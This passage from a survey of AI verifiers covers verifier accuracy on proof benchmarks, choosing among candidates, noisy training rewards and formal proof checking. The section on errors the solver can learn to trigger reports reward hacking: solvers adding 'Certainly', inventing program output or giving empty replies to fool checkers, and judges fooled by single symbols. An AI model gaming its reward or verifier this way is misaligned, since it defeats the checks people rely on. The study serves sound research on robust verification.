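Verifier scores are not comparable between test sets. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120b had a balanced accuracy of 83.9 percent, 17 points higher than on *AdvancedMathBench*. The prompts and labels differ, and *AdvancedMathBench* left out proofs that are easy to judge. When a rejection also had to include a matching explanation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1, at 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5's 64.9.

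GPT-5.5 made different mistakes from the more lenient models. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Most of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure.

The same paper shows why knowing how well a model writes proofs doesn't replace testing it as a verifier. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, so the correlation between proof-writing ability and balanced F1 was only 0.21.

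The researchers also trained a verifier on expert annotations and had it accept a proof only if all eight checks passed. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it accepted 79.4 percent of valid proofs and rejected 85.0 percent of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2 percent and rejected 80.0 percent. With so few proofs, each of these rates could easily be off by 10 points. GPT-5.5's acceptance rate for valid proofs was 15.7 points lower on these proofs than on the full set. The researchers claim only that their verifier works on new proofs, which is a weaker claim than that it works on new problems.

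*QEDBENCH* shows how overall pass rates can mislead. Experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 percent, the closest rate among the seven judges, and the paper calls this the best alignment. But DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3 percent of the good proofs and accepted 39.6 percent of the bad ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both kinds, although its pass rate was further from the experts'. It may have had an advantage because it drafted the marking schemes that the experts then revised.

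Errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were too low by 0.14 and Grok 4's by 0.15, perhaps because these models mark solutions down for omitting the details of standard steps that experts accept. A verifier tested in one field may therefore be too lenient or too strict in another.

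All seven judges gave full marks to a circular algebra proof that an expert scored 0.5 out of 1. Part of the task was to show that a certain kind of map φ leaves every rational number q unchanged, and the proof assumed φ(q) = q to derive it. The claim is true and easy to prove properly, since φ leaves 1 unchanged and respects addition and division.

### Tests outside mathematics

Fewer tests cover other subjects, and they often measure something different. *VerifierBench*, for example, tests programs that models write to check solutions, rather than the models' direct verdicts. But its scoring method would suit any test. It calculates acceptance rates for each task before averaging them, so tasks with many cases don't dominate the score, and it gives no credit when a verifier crashes or returns no decision.

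*VerifierBench* also gives a separate false acceptance rate for cases designed to fool the verifier. This practice is worth copying because ordinary wrong solutions don't reveal how easily a verifier can be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which single symbols and generic opening phrases often fooled judges. The average false acceptance rate was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1.

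Research proposals raise a different problem, because nobody can label them correct or wrong in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. They used 92 pairs that the researchers had scored confidently and at least two points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

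With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. These scores measure agreement with researchers' preferences, so they don't provide a false acceptance rate or show whether the same models can find an error in a proof.

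People labelling proofs can borrow a method from *TASTE*, in which Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. These discussions, combined with keeping only confident judgements, raised agreement with other researchers from 53 to 68 percent. Some of the disagreements arose only because one person had misread the proposal.

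## Acting on the verdicts

A system can use verdicts to choose among candidate solutions, to reward a solver during training, or to decide which solutions to check more thoroughly. The same error rate can affect these uses very differently. A verifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time can remove much of the benefit of generating many candidates, yet still train a solver about as well as a perfect verifier would.

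### Choosing among many candidates

In an experiment from October 2026, Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, had a small model with one billion parameters write 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K problems. The verifier was a program that compared each answer with the known one. Hou then reversed a random share of its verdicts and used the results to pick one solution per problem:

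| Way of choosing | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One solution at random | 20.9% |
| Majority vote on the answer | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

The solver found the right answer at least once on 77.2 percent of the problems, so no method of choosing could do better. Reversing a tenth of the verdicts lost 43 percent of the possible improvement. With 30 percent reversed, which is a balanced accuracy of 70 percent, the verifier did far worse than a majority vote, which needs no verifier. (A vote works only if answers can match, so it can't choose among proofs.)

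On average, about seven of every 32 solutions were right and 25 were wrong, so even a low false acceptance rate let in many wrong ones. A verifier with a 10 percent error rate would accept about six of the right ones and two or three of the wrong ones, for a precision of 70 percent. But the system answered only 53.1 percent of the problems correctly, because the right solutions were unevenly spread across them.

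### Where repeated sampling leads

Lu and colleagues state that if a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution, its accuracy converges to the verifier's precision. Their measure of verifier gain, precision minus the solver's unaided accuracy, relies on this. The claim is true for a single problem, but for a set of problems of mixed difficulty, precision calculated over all the solutions together usually overestimates the system's accuracy.

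Take the example verifier, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.15, and two problems that the solver gets right 90 percent and 10 percent of the time. Half of all the solver's attempts are correct, so the pooled precision is 86 percent. But the precision on each problem is:

easy problem: 0.90 × 0.90 / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.15) = 0.98

hard problem: 0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.40

Sampling solutions to each problem until the verifier accepts one therefore gives an average accuracy of 69 percent. That is 19 points above the solver's own 50 percent, but verifier gain predicts an improvement of 36 points. Verifier gain is too high because it pools acceptances across problems, and 79 percent of them come from the easy problem, while the system submits only one answer to each problem.

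Iyengar gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts. If the solver succeeds on a problem with probability p, the verifier accepts any one attempt with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. The chance of submitting a correct solution within N attempts is then:

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

For the two problems, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
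| 1 | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 | 98% | 21% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 40% | 69% |

When the solver gets only one attempt, adding a verifier lowers the success rate, because a correct solution that the verifier rejects has no replacement. Iyengar found the same with an agent that fixes software problems, whose success rate fell from 32.5 to 25.1 percent when a language-model verifier filtered its single attempt.

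Problems that the solver never gets right widen the gap further. Adding one such problem to the example lowers pooled precision to 75 percent and the average accuracy under unlimited sampling to 46 percent. The verifier will eventually accept a wrong solution to that problem, and more sampling only makes this more likely.

Hou's results fit this account. With a tenth of the verdicts reversed, pooled precision was about 70 percent, but the system answered only 53.1 percent of the problems correctly. With three tenths reversed, precision was 38 percent and the system answered 28.7 percent correctly. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement in Lu and colleagues' tests, but a correlation can be high even if the measure overstates every improvement by the same factor. Verifier gain is therefore better for ranking solver-verifier pairs than for forecasting accuracy.

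Pooling can also hide how t and f vary between problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar forecast the improvement from making nine judge calls per solution instead of one. For 64 candidates, the forecast was 10.0 points using the judges' pooled rates and 4.6 points when each question was treated separately. The actual improvement was 4.8 points. A pilot test should therefore include several attempts at each problem, and the accuracy forecast should average over problems rather than over solutions.

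The number of attempts rejected before an acceptance also helps predict whether the accepted solution is correct, so a system that reports only "accepted" leaves out useful information. Suppose a system faces one of the two problems and doesn't know which. If the verifier accepts the first attempt, the solution is correct with probability 86 percent. The probability falls to 66 percent if the first acceptance comes on the second attempt, and to 42 percent if it comes on the fourth, because each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is the hard one.

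False acceptances limit the benefit of generating solutions indefinitely until one is correct, and the best number of attempts is often small, according to Iyengar's summary of the 2024 paper *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, it makes sense to stop after a few rejections and send the problem to an expert.

### Verdicts as training rewards

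In reinforcement learning, a solver writes a group of solutions to each problem and receives a reward for each one. Here, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Let b be the share of the solver's solutions that are correct. Suppose that the verifier's errors are random, so that every correct solution has the same chance t of acceptance and every wrong one has the same chance f. The average reward in the group is then bt + (1 − b)f. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of solution gives:

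correct solution: t − bt − (1 − b)f = (1 − b)(t − f)

wrong solution: f − bt − (1 − b)f = −b(t − f)

With a perfect verifier, t − f is 1, so these would be 1 − b and −b. Random errors multiply both by t − f and change nothing else. For the example verifier, t − f is 0.75, so the learning signal is three quarters as strong. The signal disappears if t equals f and reverses if t is less than f, in which case training makes wrong solutions more common.

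In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extend this to a whole training run. In their mathematical model, random errors delay learning without changing where it ends, provided that t is greater than f and the solver sometimes gets the problem right. They tested this prediction by training a language model with three billion parameters to write Python programs with corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when t was greater than f and fell when t was less than f.

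Hou trained the GSM8K solver with the same faulty verifiers. With a tenth of the verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91 and 106 percent of the improvement from a perfect verifier, although using the faulty verifier to choose among solutions had kept only 57 percent. Random errors largely cancel in training because it averages over thousands of verdicts, whereas a single false acceptance can decide the answer to a problem when the verifier is choosing among solutions.

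Hou also argues that dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, a standard step in this kind of training, cancels the factor t − f. The cancellation is incomplete because reversed verdicts also change the spread. By Rad and colleagues' formula, when a fifth of the solutions are correct, reversing 10 percent of the verdicts still weakens the signal by about 27 percent. The optimiser, which adjusts the size of each update, may make up for this remaining loss. The comparison is rough because only one run used the perfect verifier.

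The formula also fails to predict some training results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, although t − f was still 0.4 and the formula predicts slower learning at that value, not collapse. The survey also reports that false acceptances lower performance more than false rejections do at the same t − f. In one comparison with t − f at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

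A higher score after training does not show that the verifier was accurate. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved.

### Errors the solver can learn to trigger

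The derivation assumes that t and f stay fixed while the solver learns, but they change if the verifier accepts wrong solutions because of some feature that the solver can reproduce.

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every solution containing a certain phrase, and 1 percent of the solver's wrong solutions contain it. At first, the verifier accepts all correct solutions (t = 1) and 1 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.01), so t − f is 0.99 and the verifier looks almost ideal. But a wrong solution with the phrase earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more common. If the phrase is easier to learn than the mathematics, it spreads quickly and f rises. Once every solution contains the phrase, they all earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn anything more from the rewards.

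In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding deliberate errors to a program that checked sums of long decimal numbers. They trained two models with each version. When the program accepted answers that were merely close, f rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving. Accepting any solution that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models added the word to calculations that were mostly sound.

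Accepting any solution that contained the word "python" was much more damaging. The models learned to write something resembling a program and then invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report that success fell to 0.6 percent, versus 85.6 percent with a correct checker. The damage therefore depends on what else the solver does when it produces the rewarded feature.

The initial error rate predicts this damage poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of close answers that the checker accepted, so that it rewarded errors on only one side of the true value. This lowered f at the start of training but made the final results worse, apparently because training pushed the models' answers in one direction.

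False rejections that depend on a feature are usually less harmful, because the solver can learn to avoid it. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every solution in some field of mathematics, the solver can't learn anything from those problems.

The faults in these experiments were artificial, but language-model verifiers also have faults that solvers can exploit. Some judges accept replies that contain no solution, and Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which solvers learned to produce such replies. The reward kept rising while the solvers became useless, so only an independent check of their replies could reveal the failure.

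An occasional correct reward can help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and the correct one. Using the correct checker once every ten steps was enough to restore most of the learning in the runs that had stalled. The runs that had collapsed needed a correct check every other step to avoid collapsing. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded feature alongside correct work.

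It may also help to keep retraining the verifier on the solver's latest work. Shao and colleagues did this when they trained a model to write proofs, with a language-model verifier supplying the reward. To label each new proof, they generated many verifier reports and checked whether the reported faults were real. They labelled the proof faulty if they confirmed a fault in enough reports, and correct if they confirmed none. They discarded unsettled proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

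The solver also had to assess its own proof, and the accuracy of that assessment made up 24 percent of its reward. A solver that wrote a worthless proof could still earn that 24 percent by describing the faults accurately, but earned nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts assessed those proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier's grading. But they assessed only the highest-scoring proofs after a long search, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier rewarded wrong proofs during training.

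### When to seek a strong check

A verifier can reduce the work of a strong check even when many of the solutions it accepts are wrong. If 5 percent of the solutions are correct, an expert who reads only those that the example verifier accepts will still find 90 percent of the correct ones, and will read about four solutions for each correct one instead of 20.

A graded score also lets a system accept some solutions without the strong check. Kiyani and colleagues study a policy that rejects solutions scoring below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the strong check. They prove that a policy of this kind is optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70 percent of the solutions with a score of 0.7 are correct.

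The thresholds depend on the losses from each kind of error and from running a strong check. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong solution has a loss of 20, and rejecting a correct one has a loss of 5. For a solution with score w, the expected loss is 20(1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.95, rejecting when w is below 0.20, and the strong check in between.

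A verifier that gives every solution a score equal to the base rate is calibrated, but its scores don't help to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The policy reduces the number of strong checks only if many scores are close to 0 or 1. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the share of acceptances over several checks of the same solution can serve as the score.

Since scores are rarely calibrated in practice, Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in. When the system accepts a wrong solution without a strong check, the error goes undetected, so they also send a small random share of the clear acceptances and rejections to the strong check. If the system audits 5 percent of its clear acceptances, each false acceptance it finds represents about 20. With these audits, the method keeps both error rates close to chosen limits even if the problems or the solver change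 over time. The limits hold only on average, so errors could still be frequent on one type of problem.

They tested the policy on small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each proposed digit, and on complete solutions to MATH problems:

| Task | Strong checks used on | Problems solved | Strong checks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | everything | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Sudoku | uncertain cases and audits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
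| Sudoku | nothing | 33.6% | 0 |
| Hardest MATH level | everything | 63.5% | 2.8 |
| Hardest MATH level | uncertain cases and audits | 60% | 2 |

On Sudoku, the policy avoided 46 percent of the strong checks and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. On the hardest MATH problems, it avoided 29 percent and lost 3.5 points, because the weak scores were less decisive. The savings are therefore likely to be smallest on the problems where strong checks require the most resources.

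### Questioning the solver

Before using a strong check, a system can have the verifier question the solver. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had a solver support its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. If challenged, the solver could defend the claim or change its answer. The system reported an answer only if the verifier accepted it and the solver had never changed it. The other answers could go to a stronger model or an expert.

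They tested this on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam:

| Questions | Solver and verifier | Answers reported | Reported answers correct | Withheld answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
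| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The precision of the reported answers can be misleading by itself. The two Gemini models reached 97.3 percent precision, but their withheld answers were correct nearly as often, so questioning the solver added little. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were correct less often than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge only claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

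A simpler method did at least as well on GPQA Diamond but used more model calls. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were correct. The system with Haiku needed only about three calls per question. When Haiku had to challenge every answer at least once, precision rose to 89.9 percent, but the system reported only 65 percent of the answers and needed about six calls per question.

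The two methods miss different errors. The stricter questioning withheld eight of the 12 wrong answers that all eight samples had agreed on. On the 54 percent of questions that passed both tests, 96.3 percent of the answers were correct.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when a person has asked enough questions. The evidence for a claim starts at 1. If a false claim would pass a given check with probability at most q, passing that check multiplies the evidence by 1/q. The person rejects the claim if it fails any check. If they accept it only once the evidence reaches 100, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1 percent. If q is 1/2 for every check, reaching 100 takes seven passed checks.

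The bound includes the person's own mistakes in carrying out the check, and it has to hold for a claim that has passed the earlier checks. Running the same verifier again doesn't meet that condition if its errors are shared between runs. In the earlier example with shared errors, a wrong solution that has passed one check passes the next 69 percent of the time, rather than 15 percent.

### Formal proof as a strong check

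In mathematics, the strongest check is often a formal proof checker. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that these checkers make judging prose proofs unnecessary. Once somebody has translated a theorem faithfully into Lean, an agent can search for a formal proof and Lean can check it without relying on any model's opinion. A judge then only has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. On this view, benchmarks such as *QEDBENCH* measure a skill that will soon be unnecessary.

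The best evidence for how far formal checking can reach comes from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Further computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026), also confirmed it. Reading the whole proof at ten seconds a line would take over 47,000 hours, but mathematicians can closely read the statement of the hypothesis, which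 takes only a few lines once Lean has a definition of the zeta function. No prompted verifier could have given comparable assurance about a proof that long.

Many problems, however, don't yet have a reliable formal statement. Miranda concedes that agents mostly can't yet write formal theorems that cover everything the original requires. Even a small difference in definitions can make a true claim false. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the true claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" becomes false if the translator uses that subtraction. A formal statement can also be too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem.

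Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that automatically translated answers into Lean before proving them and had a precision of 84.5 percent. Lean checks proofs reliably, so most of the remaining errors probably come from wrong translations. A language model that judges whether a translation is faithful is also a weak verifier, with its own t and f, though it has much less text to read.

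A faithful statement may not be enough either, since the solver still has to formalise the proof. Miranda considers this the tractable part, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it can fail even when the prose proof is correct. For a claim about an experiment or a medical diagnosis, a formal proof could establish only what follows from the assumptions.

Until formalising a proof takes little effort, people can use a weak verifier to choose which prose proofs are worth formalising. When a formal statement is available and agents can complete the proof at reasonable cost, Lean's result should override the verifier's acceptance, and experts should spend their remaining time checking the formal statement.
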